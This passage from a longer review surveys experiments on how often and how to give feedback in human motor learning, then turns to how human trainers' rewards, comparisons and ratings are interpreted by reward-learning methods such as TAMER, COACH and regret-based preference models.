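Physical guidance is the most forceful kind of correction because it makes the learner perform the right movement. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) had people practise moving to a target with either physical guidance or knowledge of results, on either a frequent or a faded schedule. The group given frequent physical guidance did worst on the later test. On a transfer test with a changed task, both groups with frequent feedback were less accurate than the groups with faded feedback.

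In that experiment, a physical block stopped the arm at the target. Williams, Tremblay and Carnahan (2016) recall in *It Pays to Go Off-Track* that participants reported moving quickly and not concentrating on where to stop. They repeated the right movement many times without having to stop the arm themselves. Behaviour cloning has a related weakness, because a learner that has only seen the right path gets no practice at returning to it.

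Williams and colleagues also tested the opposite of guidance. Twenty-seven adults traced a curve on a screen with a stylus attached to a small robotic arm. Whenever they strayed outside a narrow band around the curve, the arm pulled one group back toward the curve, pushed another further away, and left a third alone. Everyone saw their tracing and their time after each of 100 attempts.

During practice, the group that the arm pushed away made errors of about 2 millimetres, while the other two groups made errors of a little over 0.8 millimetres. The group that the arm pulled back was also by far the fastest, taking 9.6 seconds per curve compared with 16.4 for the group it left alone. They may have hurried because they knew the arm would keep them on course.

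In a test without forces a day later, the people who had practised against the push traced the curve more accurately than those who had practised with the pull. They were also more accurate on a mirror image of the curve, which nobody had practised. But people who had practised without forces did about as well as the push group, and neither test showed reliable differences between the groups once the researchers combined accuracy with speed. With nine people in each group, the experiment gives some evidence that pulling learners back teaches them less than pushing them away, but no evidence that pushing them away teaches them more than leaving them alone.

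### Speaking up only about large errors

A trainer who uses *bandwidth feedback* comments only when an error exceeds some limit, so the learner can infer from her silence that the attempt was good enough. The learner can't infer this if a coach comments on every third throw regardless of how the throws went.

Bandwidth feedback also becomes less frequent automatically as the learner improves. Suppose the limit is 50 milliseconds and a learner's errors follow a bell curve centred on the goal. She receives feedback on about 62% of her attempts when her standard deviation is 100 milliseconds, and on about 10% once it falls to 30. By then she rarely gets feedback on the small random errors that she would do better to ignore.

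Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski (2013), in *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill*, tested bandwidth feedback on 30 boys aged about 11, who spent 16 weeks learning a round-off followed by a tucked backward somersault and made 640 attempts each. Half heard about every error they made and how to correct it. The other half heard only about errors in a few key body positions, such as the take-off and the landing, which 26 experienced coaches had picked out from a recording. This second group received about 5.5 pieces of information per session, compared with 7.9 for the first.

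The day after training ended, three judges scored the boys who had been told only about key errors roughly 0.6 points higher on a 10-point scale. A week later the gap was about 0.7 points. Both gaps are more than three standard deviations of the boys' scores, which is very large. The results are also unusual in coming from months of practice in a real sport.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the two groups also heard different things. The limit applied to the kind of error and not to its size, so the boys with fewer comments heard only about the faults that mattered most. Testing whether hearing fewer comments helped would require a third group that heard just as few, but about errors picked at random.

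### Where frequent feedback helped

Most of the experiments behind the guidance hypothesis used short movements in which people had to get a single number right. Experiments on complicated skills have sometimes found the opposite. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, found that people learned slalom-like movements on a ski simulator better with frequent feedback. Swinnen, Lee and colleagues gave one group continuous feedback while they performed a coordination pattern. That group produced the pattern better than two others, and still did better in later tests, whether the test restricted people's vision, left it normal or added to it. But with the Lissajous display described earlier, which also gave feedback during the movement, error rose sharply as soon as the display disappeared.

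One explanation is that a beginner on a ski simulator can't yet sense what she is doing wrong, so she loses little if frequent feedback leads her to neglect her own senses. Age may matter for a similar reason. In the earlier research that Wilkes reviews, adults usually learned less when they heard every result, and so did children with cerebral palsy, but other children did not.

A trainer also has to decide how to spread her comments over the parts of a movement. In the experiments in *When to Provide Knowledge of Results During Motor Learning*, people learned to time a movement made up of several segments. They did worse, both in practice and later, when feedback stayed on the same segment for many attempts in a row, probably because they focused on that segment and neglected the movement as a whole. Action-level feedback carries the same risk when a trainer keeps commenting on one step.

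The best frequency of feedback can differ between two features of the same movement. In *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing*, Wulf, Lee and Schmidt (1994) taught people three patterns that had the same rhythm but took different total times. They varied feedback about rhythm and feedback about total time separately, giving each on either all or half of the attempts.

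The patterns shared a rhythm, and people who received feedback on it after only half their attempts learned it better. The frequency of feedback on total time made no difference on patterns they had practised, but people who received it after every attempt were more accurate when they had to perform the rhythm at a new tempo.

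## What pooled studies and replications say about the guidance hypothesis

The experiments on feedback frequency disagree, and most had only a few dozen participants. A *meta-analysis* combines many experiments into a single estimate. Researchers convert each result into a common unit, usually *Hedges' g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the frequency studies below, a positive g means that people who received less feedback did better. If g is 0.2, the average person who received less feedback did better than about 58% of those who received more.

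Pooling reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that the experiments share. Suppose less feedback helps by 0.2 standard deviations, and many laboratories test this with 15 people per group. Groups that small have to differ by about 0.75 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, so only about 8% of the experiments will. If laboratories publish only the significant results in the expected direction, the published average will be about 0.9, more than four times the true effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 (80% *power*), a laboratory would need almost 400 people per group.

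### A reversal under special conditions

Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, pooled 40 studies that compared feedback after every attempt with some reduced schedule, including summaries and bandwidth feedback. Another 44 studies left out too many figures to be usable. Marschall and colleagues still counted how many studies in each set supported the guidance hypothesis, meaning that they found a significant difference in the predicted direction:

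| | During practice | Minutes later | A day or more later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled effect of less feedback on accuracy (g) | −0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Usable studies that supported the hypothesis | 14 of 25 | 11 of 22 | 15 of 25 |
| Unusable studies that supported it | 4 of 43 | 2 of 28 | 4 of 23 |

The pooled effects are in the predicted directions but small, and the effect on the test minutes later isn't significant. Adding two or three studies that found no effect would bring the other two pooled effects below 0.2, and the bottom row suggests that such studies exist. Researchers seem to have reported their figures more fully when the results supported the hypothesis.

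Small experiments usually miss small effects, so the bottom row doesn't refute the hypothesis. On the latest test, 19 of all 48 studies supported it, far more than chance would produce. That could reflect a real effect, selective publication or both. Selective emphasis within papers may also have made the evidence look stronger. Marschall and colleagues describe a 1989 paper by Wulf and Schmidt with 23 results, of which six were significant and only one supported the reversal, but Wulf and Schmidt treated that one result as general support.

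Marschall and colleagues then looked for *moderators*, features of a study that change the size of the effect. They divided the studies in several ways and found a reversal in 7 of 20 subsets. The reversal appeared in laboratory tasks but not in sports. It was strongest when people practised more than 90 times, where less feedback lowered performance by 0.26 standard deviations during practice and raised it by 0.55 a day or more later. It was also clearer in studies the researchers had rated poor than in those rated good.

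Some subsets contained only a handful of studies, so these conditions are tentative. The paper is also inconsistent about one of them. According to the abstract, the reversal requires a task in which people adjust a movement they already know, such as making it faster. In the results, however, such tasks alone showed no significant effect, and the reversal appeared when people also had to learn a new movement pattern.

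### Larger analyses and no clear effect

*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before the analysis. They found 74 eligible articles, most of them missing data. They asked the authors for the missing data, and when that failed they measured the points on published graphs. This gave them 37 studies with 1,145 people.

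The advantage of less feedback was 0.06 soon after practice and 0.21 about a day later. The guidance hypothesis predicts such an increase, but the difference between the two figures was well within chance (p = 0.47). That p-value implies that the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of about 0.26 to an increase of about 0.56.

McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, screened 1,662 articles and included 61 papers, with 75 comparisons and 2,228 people. They found that giving feedback less often had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or on delayed tests, and that the effect did not change significantly between these times. Results varied widely between studies, but none of the moderators they tested explained the variation. They also used z-curve,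 which estimates the power of a set of studies from the strength of their significant results, and concluded that these studies were severely underpowered. The average comparison had about 30 people, the same number as in the example of two groups of 15 above.

Underpowered studies that find no significant effect don't show that there is none. Less feedback may still help modestly, or help a lot in some tasks and hurt in others. Neither analysis shows that feedback after every attempt is better. To show that frequency doesn't matter, researchers would have to rule out every difference large enough to care about, and the present data are too imprecise to do that.

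The general evidence is therefore too weak to justify a coach either withholding a useful comment for the learner's own good or commenting on every throw. Marschall and colleagues similarly conclude that trainers needn't give feedback after every attempt. A coach can reasonably decide when to comment by weighing the effort a comment takes against how much information it gives the learner.

### Newer experiments on both sides

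Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, had 60 young adults practise balancing on a seesaw for 12 attempts of 30 seconds. A screen showed them how far they were from level on all, two-thirds, one-third or none of the attempts, depending on their group. Only the group with feedback on two-thirds of attempts balanced better than before practice, both immediately afterwards and a day later. The group with feedback on every attempt got worse between those two tests.

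Marco-Ahulló and colleagues conclude that the results support the guidance hypothesis, but no two groups differed significantly on any test. One group can improve significantly while another doesn't, even when the difference between them is small. The researchers also chose their sample size to detect an effect of 1.3 standard deviations, about six times the delayed effect in the preregistered meta-analysis.

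Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016) found the opposite in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*. Twenty blindfolded people learned to reach for a target with an unusual movement, similar to a hook punch in boxing. A tone grew louder the further their joints strayed from the correct pattern. Ten people heard it on every practice attempt and ten on every second attempt. When tested without the tone, both straight after practice and the next day, those who had heard it every time made smaller errors. The guidance hypothesis also predicts that frequent feedback makes movements more variable, but the groups did not differ in variability on either test. With ten people per group, the study is no stronger evidence than the small experiments that favour less feedback.

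*An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory* (McKay, 2020), a doctoral thesis, describes a somewhat larger test in which 56 people putted golf balls under a curtain towards a target they couldn't see. They made 50 practice putts. Some were told how far the ball had stopped from the target after every putt, and the others after half of their putts, on a faded schedule in which feedback became less frequent as practice went on. The next day they all putted without feedback, first to the same target and then to a more distant one.

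After McKay adjusted for people's accuracy before practice, those who had heard every result did better overall, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). They had started out much worse, missing by an average of 52 centimetres compared with 36 for the others, so the result depended heavily on the adjustment. After McKay recruited 16 more people and assigned them in a way that tended to even out the groups' starting accuracy, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.265).

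Neither analysis found the reversal that the guidance hypothesis predicts. McKay points out that the golfers' accuracy improved sharply as soon as feedback began, which suggests that they needed it. This weakens the objection that they could feel how well they had putted and so never came to depend on feedback. McKay and Ste-Marie (2020) describe the effects as trivially small in the published version, *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning*. Even with 72 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.2.

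### Complex skills and beginners

These results may differ because the best amount of feedback depends on the task and the learner. *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning* (Akizuki, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2025) cites Wulf and Shea (2002) and Guadagnoli and Lee (2004) for this idea. A beginner at a complex skill has a lot to keep track of, and feedback during the movement reduces that burden by showing her what to do. This help may outweigh the dependence it creates. On a simple task she needs less help, so the dependence matters more.

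Some experiments fit this account. Akizuki and colleagues cite one in which feedback during the movement helped people learn on a realistic rowing simulator, and another in which it particularly helped less skilled people learn to shift their weight. In their own first experiment, 42 people learned to squeeze a device with a force that matched a line on a screen. Those who watched their force while squeezing made the smallest errors during practice. A week later, without feedback, they made larger errors than those who saw their results only after each attempt. Everyone received feedback on every attempt, so this reversal concerns the delay of feedback rather than its frequency.

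The pooled studies only partly support the idea. Marschall and colleagues found the reversal in laboratory tasks but not in sports, as one would expect if complexity matters. They suggest the difference may instead arise because athletes can often see their results for themselves. A golfer who sees the ball miss the hole has feedback whether or not her coach speaks. Complexity and visible results tend to go together in sports, so comparing sports with laboratory tasks can't separate the two explanations.

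The larger analysis by McKay, Hussien and colleagues found no significant moderators. This is weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that the effect of feedback frequency depends on conditions such as task complexity, because comparing two subsets takes more data than estimating one average. If half the studies used simple tasks and half used complex ones, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be twice that for the overall average. Studies with too little data to show whether frequency matters are even less able to show which conditions change its effect.

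Research on children doesn't show a simple relationship between skill and the benefit of reduced feedback either. The systematic review *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped* covers studies of tasks such as throwing at a target. Among typically developing children, two studies found that reduced feedback led to better retention and two found no significant difference. Children with cerebral palsy retained more with reduced feedback, while autistic children retained more with continuous feedback. The cerebral palsy result is not what we would expect if less skilled learners always needed more feedback, but it and the autism result each come from a single study.

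### Letting learners choose

If the best schedule depends on the learner, a trainer could let learners decide when to receive feedback. They may know when they are unsure of a movement, and having a choice may motivate them. To test whether choosing helps, researchers pair each learner who chooses with a *yoked* partner, who receives feedback on the same schedule without choosing it.

In a 1997 experiment by Janelle and colleagues, people practised throwing tennis balls with their weaker hand. The 12 who could ask for video feedback and advice whenever they wanted later threw more accurately and with better form than their 12 yoked partners. Many similar experiments followed, and researchers recommended self-chosen practice for sports coaching, physiotherapy and medical training.

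McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, pooled 52 experiments with 2,061 people, in which learners made choices about feedback, other parts of practice, or irrelevant details such as the colour of a golf ball. The simple average benefit of choosing was 0.44 standard deviations on tests at least a day later. But the benefit appeared only in the published experiments, not in those reported only in theses.

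The researchers then used a model that estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and corrects the average for this. The estimated benefit fell to 0.107, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.18. That interval excludes zero, but it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about publication. McKay, Yantha and colleagues also examined the p-values of the significant results. A real effect should produce more very low p-values than values just under 0.05, and they found no convincing sign of that pattern. They conclude that the benefit is small and indistinguishable from zero on this evidence.

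McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023), in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs*, reanalysed this research together with studies that tried to raise learners' expectations of success. The 2022 preprint estimates the studies' average power at 6%. Studies of a nonexistent effect would reach significance 5% of the time, so these studies could hardly distinguish a real effect from none.

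St. Germain et al. (2025), in *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition*, list several larger experiments that also failed to find the benefit, many of them preregistered. In the forearm experiment described earlier, choosing when to receive feedback made no detectable difference either. Akizuki and colleagues did find a benefit in a second experiment. People who chose before each attempt whether to see their grip force during or after the squeeze made smaller errors a week later than their yoked partners. But the pooled evidence gives reason to doubt results like this one, which came from groups of 17 people.

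### Real-time feedback from AI

In school physical education, AI systems can now track students through cameras or wearable sensors and correct them while they practise. He and colleagues reviewed 18 such studies, and the very large average benefit described earlier comes from 11 of them. Leaving out the study with the largest effect reduces the average from 1.48 to 1.18 standard deviations. The effect in a new setting could plausibly range from −1.0 to 4.0. He and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because the studies are likely biased, their results are very inconsistent, and their outcomes don't directly measure lasting learning.

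The average effect of 1.48 is about seven times the effects that Marschall and colleagues found for feedback frequency, but the two measure different things. The physical education studies mostly compare AI feedback with ordinary teaching. A system that follows every student probably comments more often, sooner and on different things than a teacher with a full class, so the average can't show which of these changes helped.

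The pooled results also can't be used to test the guidance hypothesis, because they include no later measure of retention or transfer. A test would have to compare students who got automated feedback on every attempt with students who got it on only some, several weeks after the feedback stopped.

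## Experiments on human trainers: what people mean by their feedback

A robot that learns its goal from a trainer saying "good" must work out what the trainer meant. The trainer may have meant that the last action was right, or only that it was better than what the robot usually does.

To learn what people mean by their feedback, researchers ask them to train simulated animals and robots and study the feedback they give. Such experiments are less common than one might expect. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of research on learning from preferences from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with human trainers other than their inventors.

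### Rewards for what should happen next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a computer game, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. At any moment people could use the mouse to send her a reward between −1 and 1, and by clicking on an object they could say that the reward was about that object. (The learning program ignored this detail, which was there only to show what people meant.)

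The instructions described these rewards as feedback, so people should have rewarded an object only when Sophie had just used it. Eight of the 18 people gave fewer than half of their object rewards this way. Fifteen people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, even though this was no achievement. They seem to have meant "use this next", and many said so in interviews, but the program treated each reward as a judgment of what Sophie had just done.

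People also gave more praise than blame. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people favored positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they believed she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have stopped giving negative rewards because she didn't visibly react to them. Either way, a learner that treats zero as neutral will mistake some encouragement for approval of its actions.

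Despite these misreadings, 17 of the 18 people managed to teach Sophie the task. But they had to adapt to her, and many stopped giving rewards about particular objects once they noticed that such rewards had no special effect.

### Rewards as messages

A parent who gives a child a sweet for using the toilet might want the child to do it again to get more sweets, or to conclude that using the toilet is right. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tests which aim people have when they reward or punish a learner.

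In the first experiment, 39 people helped train a "school" of virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. They watched 24 dogs take one step each, which together covered every possible step on a grid of nine tiles. After each step they moved a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

People's feedback makes much more sense as a series of messages about which steps were right than as a set of incentives. Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback under which a dog that only wanted rewards would do best to walk in circles. If they had meant the rewards as incentives, they should have avoided rewarding the dog for anything except getting home. The kind of reward made no detectable difference. Among another 80 people, 36 of the 40 who used a purely physical scale (such as shocks and biscuits) gave feedback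 with the same flaw, as did 35 of the 40 who used a purely spoken one (such as scolding and praise).

People may not have expected the dog to circle, because real dogs get tired of walking. Ho and colleagues partly address this by asking the same people whether a dog would like various mixtures of punishment and reward, and using the answers to decide whether some of the circles would be worthwhile for a dog. But they didn't ask how much a dog would mind the extra steps.

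Even people who all use rewards as messages don't send the same message. Ho and colleagues found two large groups with different habits:

- 15 people rewarded steps in the right direction and punished steps in the wrong one.
- 16 people rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished steps into the garden.

All but five people in the second group had mentioned the house when asked what the dogs should learn, so most of them understood the task. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later. But the same praise means "that was the right move" from one trainer and "you're allowed to be there" from another. A dog that confuses the two may treat permission as an instruction and never reach the house.

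People also seem to interpret punishment they receive as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), people expected a harmless punishment that communicated something to work as well as a harmful one.

### The same step after different histories

If a reward is a message about the learner's progress, its meaning depends on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told people that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and in the first two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary.

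People rated the first step of that third round on a scale from −50 to 50:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight across the green tiles | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: the same long route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that the other two groups criticized. Those two groups did not differ reliably from each other. Because each person saw only one kind of dog, the experiment doesn't follow any one trainer as her dog improves.

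In a later experiment by Ho and colleagues, 41 people trained a dog over 13 game days. The dog became faultless on the fifth day and stayed faultless for a week, whatever feedback they gave. On a scale from −1 to 1, their rewards for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day, but still averaged about 0.43 on the day after that week. In a shorter version of the experiment, people's estimates of the dog's ability closely matched its true ability (an average correlation of 0.95), so they had the information needed to judge the dog against its own standard.

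Trainers sometimes praise more often as a learner improves. In Thomaz and colleagues' kitchen experiment, people gave more rewards per action as training went on, at least over the first three quarters, and some explained that they had realised their feedback was working. A trainer may therefore give smaller rewards because the learner has improved, or more rewards because she has gained confidence in the method.

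### Two ways to read a reward: TAMER and COACH

In TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the learner trains a model to predict how much the trainer would reward each action in each situation, and then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't add up predicted rewards over future steps, because the method assumes that the trainer's feedback is a judgment that already accounts for the consequences. The method also assumes that she would judge the same action the same way at any stage of training.

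In their own method, COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues instead treat feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, or how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. A positive reward makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger reward has a larger effect. The learner doesn't store predictions of feedback.

The delivery robot's routes show why this matters. With the trainer's values from earlier (a cost of 1 per step and 3 more on carpet), routes A, B and C are worth −22, −14 and −15. If the trainer rewards advantage, her feedback depends on the route the robot usually takes:

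| Usual route | Feedback for A | Feedback for C | Feedback for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +7 | +8 |
| C | −7 | 0 | +1 |
| B | −8 | −1 | 0 |

B gets the best feedback in every row, but numbers from different rows aren't comparable. Suppose the robot usually takes A, tries C and receives +7. It adopts C, later tries B and receives +1. A TAMER robot predicts 7 for C and 1 for B, so it goes back to C. A COACH robot responds to the +1 by choosing B more often, as the trainer intended.

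MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH approaches a policy that small changes can't improve if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average. The feedback can also include a bonus, as long as the bonus is the same for every action in a given situation. The bonus raises the probability of each action, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so its effects cancel on average. COACH can therefore still learn despite some of the indiscriminate encouragement that Sophie received, but it can't interpret a reward for something the learner hasn't done yet.

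A trainer's reaction time also makes it harder to tell which action the feedback refers to. MacGlashan and colleagues put the delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken 6 to 24 further actions by the time the trainer pressed a button. Their version of TAMER spread each reward evenly over that interval, while COACH applied it to the action six steps back and, with decreasing strength, to earlier ones.

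With COACH, a small wheeled robot with a camera learned each of five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test of TAMER, the trainer first gave the robot many quick rewards for standing still near a ball. Later, when it stood still correctly, she gave it a single reward and it drove off. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its prediction for standing still below its prediction for moving forward.

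This comparison favours COACH because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately praised behaviours less once the robot had learned them, which is the strategy COACH is designed for. The results are also descriptive, with no count of repeated trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to a learner that sees only the raw pixels of the game Minecraft, whereas the wheeled robot relied on image features the researchers designed by hand.

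Ordinary people seem to judge an action partly against the learner's past and partly against a fixed standard, so their feedback doesn't quite match either TAMER or pure advantage. TAMER can't explain why people praised a step by a bad dog but punished the same step by a good one. If feedback were pure advantage, a dog that repeated its usual "alright" route would have received about zero, but it received −18.3. A dog that had been faultless for a week would have received zero for its correct steps, but it received 0.43.

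### What a comparison refers to

Comparisons avoid some of these problems, because a general tendency to be encouraging doesn't change which of two clips someone prefers. But a preference between clips is ambiguous too. As mentioned earlier, people may judge a clip by its total reward, as most methods assume, or by its regret. For a predictable environment, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define regret as follows:

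regret = (best total possible from the clip's start) − (reward during the clip + best total possible from its end)

Suppose the delivery robot is five steps from the door, and a strip of carpet one step wide spans the corridor ahead. In the first clip, the robot turns around and drives two steps away from the door over bare floor. In the second, it drives two steps towards the door, crossing the carpet.

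| | Driving away | Driving towards the door |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −5 |
| Best total possible afterwards | −10 | −3 |
| Best total possible from the start | −8 | −8 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Driving away is better by 3 points on total reward, but driving towards the door is better by 4 on regret. Under the choice formula from earlier with β = 1, a trainer who judges by total reward prefers the clip of driving away 95% of the time, and one who judges by regret prefers the clip of driving towards the door 98% of the time.

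Most people would probably prefer the second clip, since the robot has to cross the carpet anyway. Both clips have two steps, so a learner that assumes people compare clips by total reward can explain the preference only by the carpet. It would wrongly infer that the trainer likes the robot to drive over carpet.

Interpreting preferences as comparisons of total reward causes another problem when clips are equally long. If every step earns 1 point instead of losing 1, both totals rise by the same amount and every preference stays the same. But a robot that earns a point per step gets the highest total by never reaching its goal. Under the regret interpretation, the change would alter which clips look good, so the learner could detect the mistake.

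Knox and colleagues tested the two readings on online workers, who compared clips of an agent moving through a grid of roads towards a destination. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than total reward did, and policies learned from those choices by assuming regret fitted their preferences better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but developers assume total reward. The model the developers train may then represent how good each action is compared with the best one available, even though they use it as a reward.

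Regret and COACH's advantage are closely related, but regret compares an action with the best behaviour, while COACH's advantage compares it with the learner's usual behaviour. A trainer who judges by regret must therefore recognise the best action, which is hard without expertise in the task. Luck also complicates feedback, since someone who watches an agent buy a winning lottery ticket might approve of the result or disapprove of the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either one and that training or interface design can influence which they choose, so it would make sense to tell trainers which to judge.

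Total reward and regret always rank two attempts the same way if both start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance. Cutting attempts into clips creates the ambiguity, because a clip leaves out what happens next.

### Comparing groups of clips

A trainer can also compare whole groups of clips at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a tool that arranges clips by similarity on a circular chart. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The software turns this one judgment into as many pairwise comparisons as there are clips in the larger group.

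Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, once with this tool and once with ordinary pairs. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Preferences that contradicted the simulator's reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |

People also gave 86.7% more preferences on average with the group tool, and in seven of the ten cases it led to the better robot. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant, because the sample was small.

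The two tools differed in who chose the clips as well as in how many clips each judgment covered. The software chose which pairs to compare, but people making groups could see all the clips at once and choose for themselves, which they did about a third of the time. A simulation suggests that this choice matters. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave each method the same number of preferences, software-chosen groups led to worse results than pairs. Groups that a simulated user chose to cover the range from bad to good did better than software-chosen groups and possibly better than pairs. Grouping by itself seems to help mainly by producing more labels.

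The extra labels took more effort. Participants found the group tool more useful and efficient but harder to use, and even the participant whose robot scored highest said that comparing pairs was less mentally demanding.

### Ratings and their scales

Kharyal and colleagues let eight people decide for themselves what a rating such as "7" meant while they watched clips of two simulated robots, one reaching for a target and one hopping. Participants could use as many rating levels as they liked, and could add a new level below the lowest if they saw a clip worse than any before. They could also replay or skip clips.

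The trainers' scales ended up with between 4 and 12 levels, and some trainers used a level for only one clip. A 3 could therefore be near the top of one person's scale and near the bottom of another's. A person's scale can also drift, because she rates the early clips before she knows how good or bad the later ones will be. Kharyal and colleagues cite medical research on *response shift*, a change in people's internal standards over time.

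People often gave different ratings to clips that the simulator's reward function scored about equally. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people care about things the reward function leaves out. The differences could also come from inconsistent rating, which the researchers could have checked by having people rate some clips twice.

How a learner interprets the rating scale makes a large difference. An earlier method assumes that each rating level covers a fixed range of total reward. Kharyal and colleagues' method uses only the order of the ratings, so a higher-rated clip should have a higher total than a lower-rated one. They trained robots with both methods, each time on 100 ratings from one person. The hopping robot reached an average score of 1,410 with order alone and 724 with fixed ranges. The reaching robot also did better with order alone. They never mixed different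 people's ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method would work with raters who use different scales.

Using only the order of ratings makes them more like comparisons, but Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest that preferences derived from a person's ratings may still differ from those she would state directly.

### Time and effort

Kompatscher and colleagues also timed themselves teaching three simulated robots new tricks with the group tool. They cite earlier work by Christiano and colleagues in which pairs were enough to teach a backflip. The figures allow a rough comparison with the ratings in Kharyal and colleagues' study:

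| Feedback | Labels | Time | Labels per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups: standing up | 601 | 35 minutes | 17 |
| Groups: the splits | 616 | 40 minutes | 15 |
| Groups: a double backflip | 1,032 | 34 minutes | 30 |
| Pairs: a backflip | 900 | Under an hour | More than 15 |
| Ratings: both robots | 274 | About an hour | About 5 |

The rating figure is too low because the hour included instructions, practice and questionnaires. The tool's group figures are inflated because one judgment counts as several labels. The clips and tasks also differed, so the table shows only the rough scale. With any of these methods, a person can give hundreds of labels an hour.

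Which method takes less effort probably depends on the material. Shah and colleagues' workers were faster at comparing than at scoring, but many of their tasks used material people can take in at a glance, such as circles and photographs. With videos, people have to watch two clips for each comparison but only one for each rating. Kharyal and colleagues' participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three didn't fill in the workload questionnaire and nobody tried comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less demanding than comparing.

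## Experiments on simulated and physical robots: corrections, ratings and comparisons

A person giving fifteen labels a minute would need about 11 hours to give 10,000. Researchers who want to compare many kinds of feedback therefore usually replace the person with a program that knows the true reward function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) does this for six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six environments had robots that run, hop or swim, one had a robot arm, and three had cars in traffic.

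### Six kinds of simulated feedback

For each environment, the researchers trained expert policies on the true reward function and saved copies at different stages of training, so that some copies were clumsy and others skilled. They recorded how these copies behaved, cut the recordings into 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, and had a program produce six kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the simulated trainer did | What the reward model learned |
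|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scored a segment from 1 to 10 by its total reward | To predict the score |
| Comparison | Picked the segment with the higher total | To rank that segment higher |
| Correction | Let the experts replay a segment from its first moment, and kept the best replay if it beat the original | To rank the replay above the original |
| Demonstration | Presented the same replays without the originals | To rank the replay above random behaviour |
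| Description | Grouped similar moments and gave each group's average reward | To predict that average |
| Comparison of descriptions | Picked the better of two groups | To rank that group higher |

The reward model predicts a reward for each step and adds these up over a segment. Metz and colleagues trained it to match numerical feedback, and used the Bradley–Terry formula for rankings. They then trained a new policy on the predicted rewards and measured its performance by the true rewards. They repeated this with five sets of feedback.

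Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. Across the environments, other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the kind most developers use. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the experts. In others, such as those with the swimming robot and a four-legged "ant", the policies were much worse than ones trained on the true reward.

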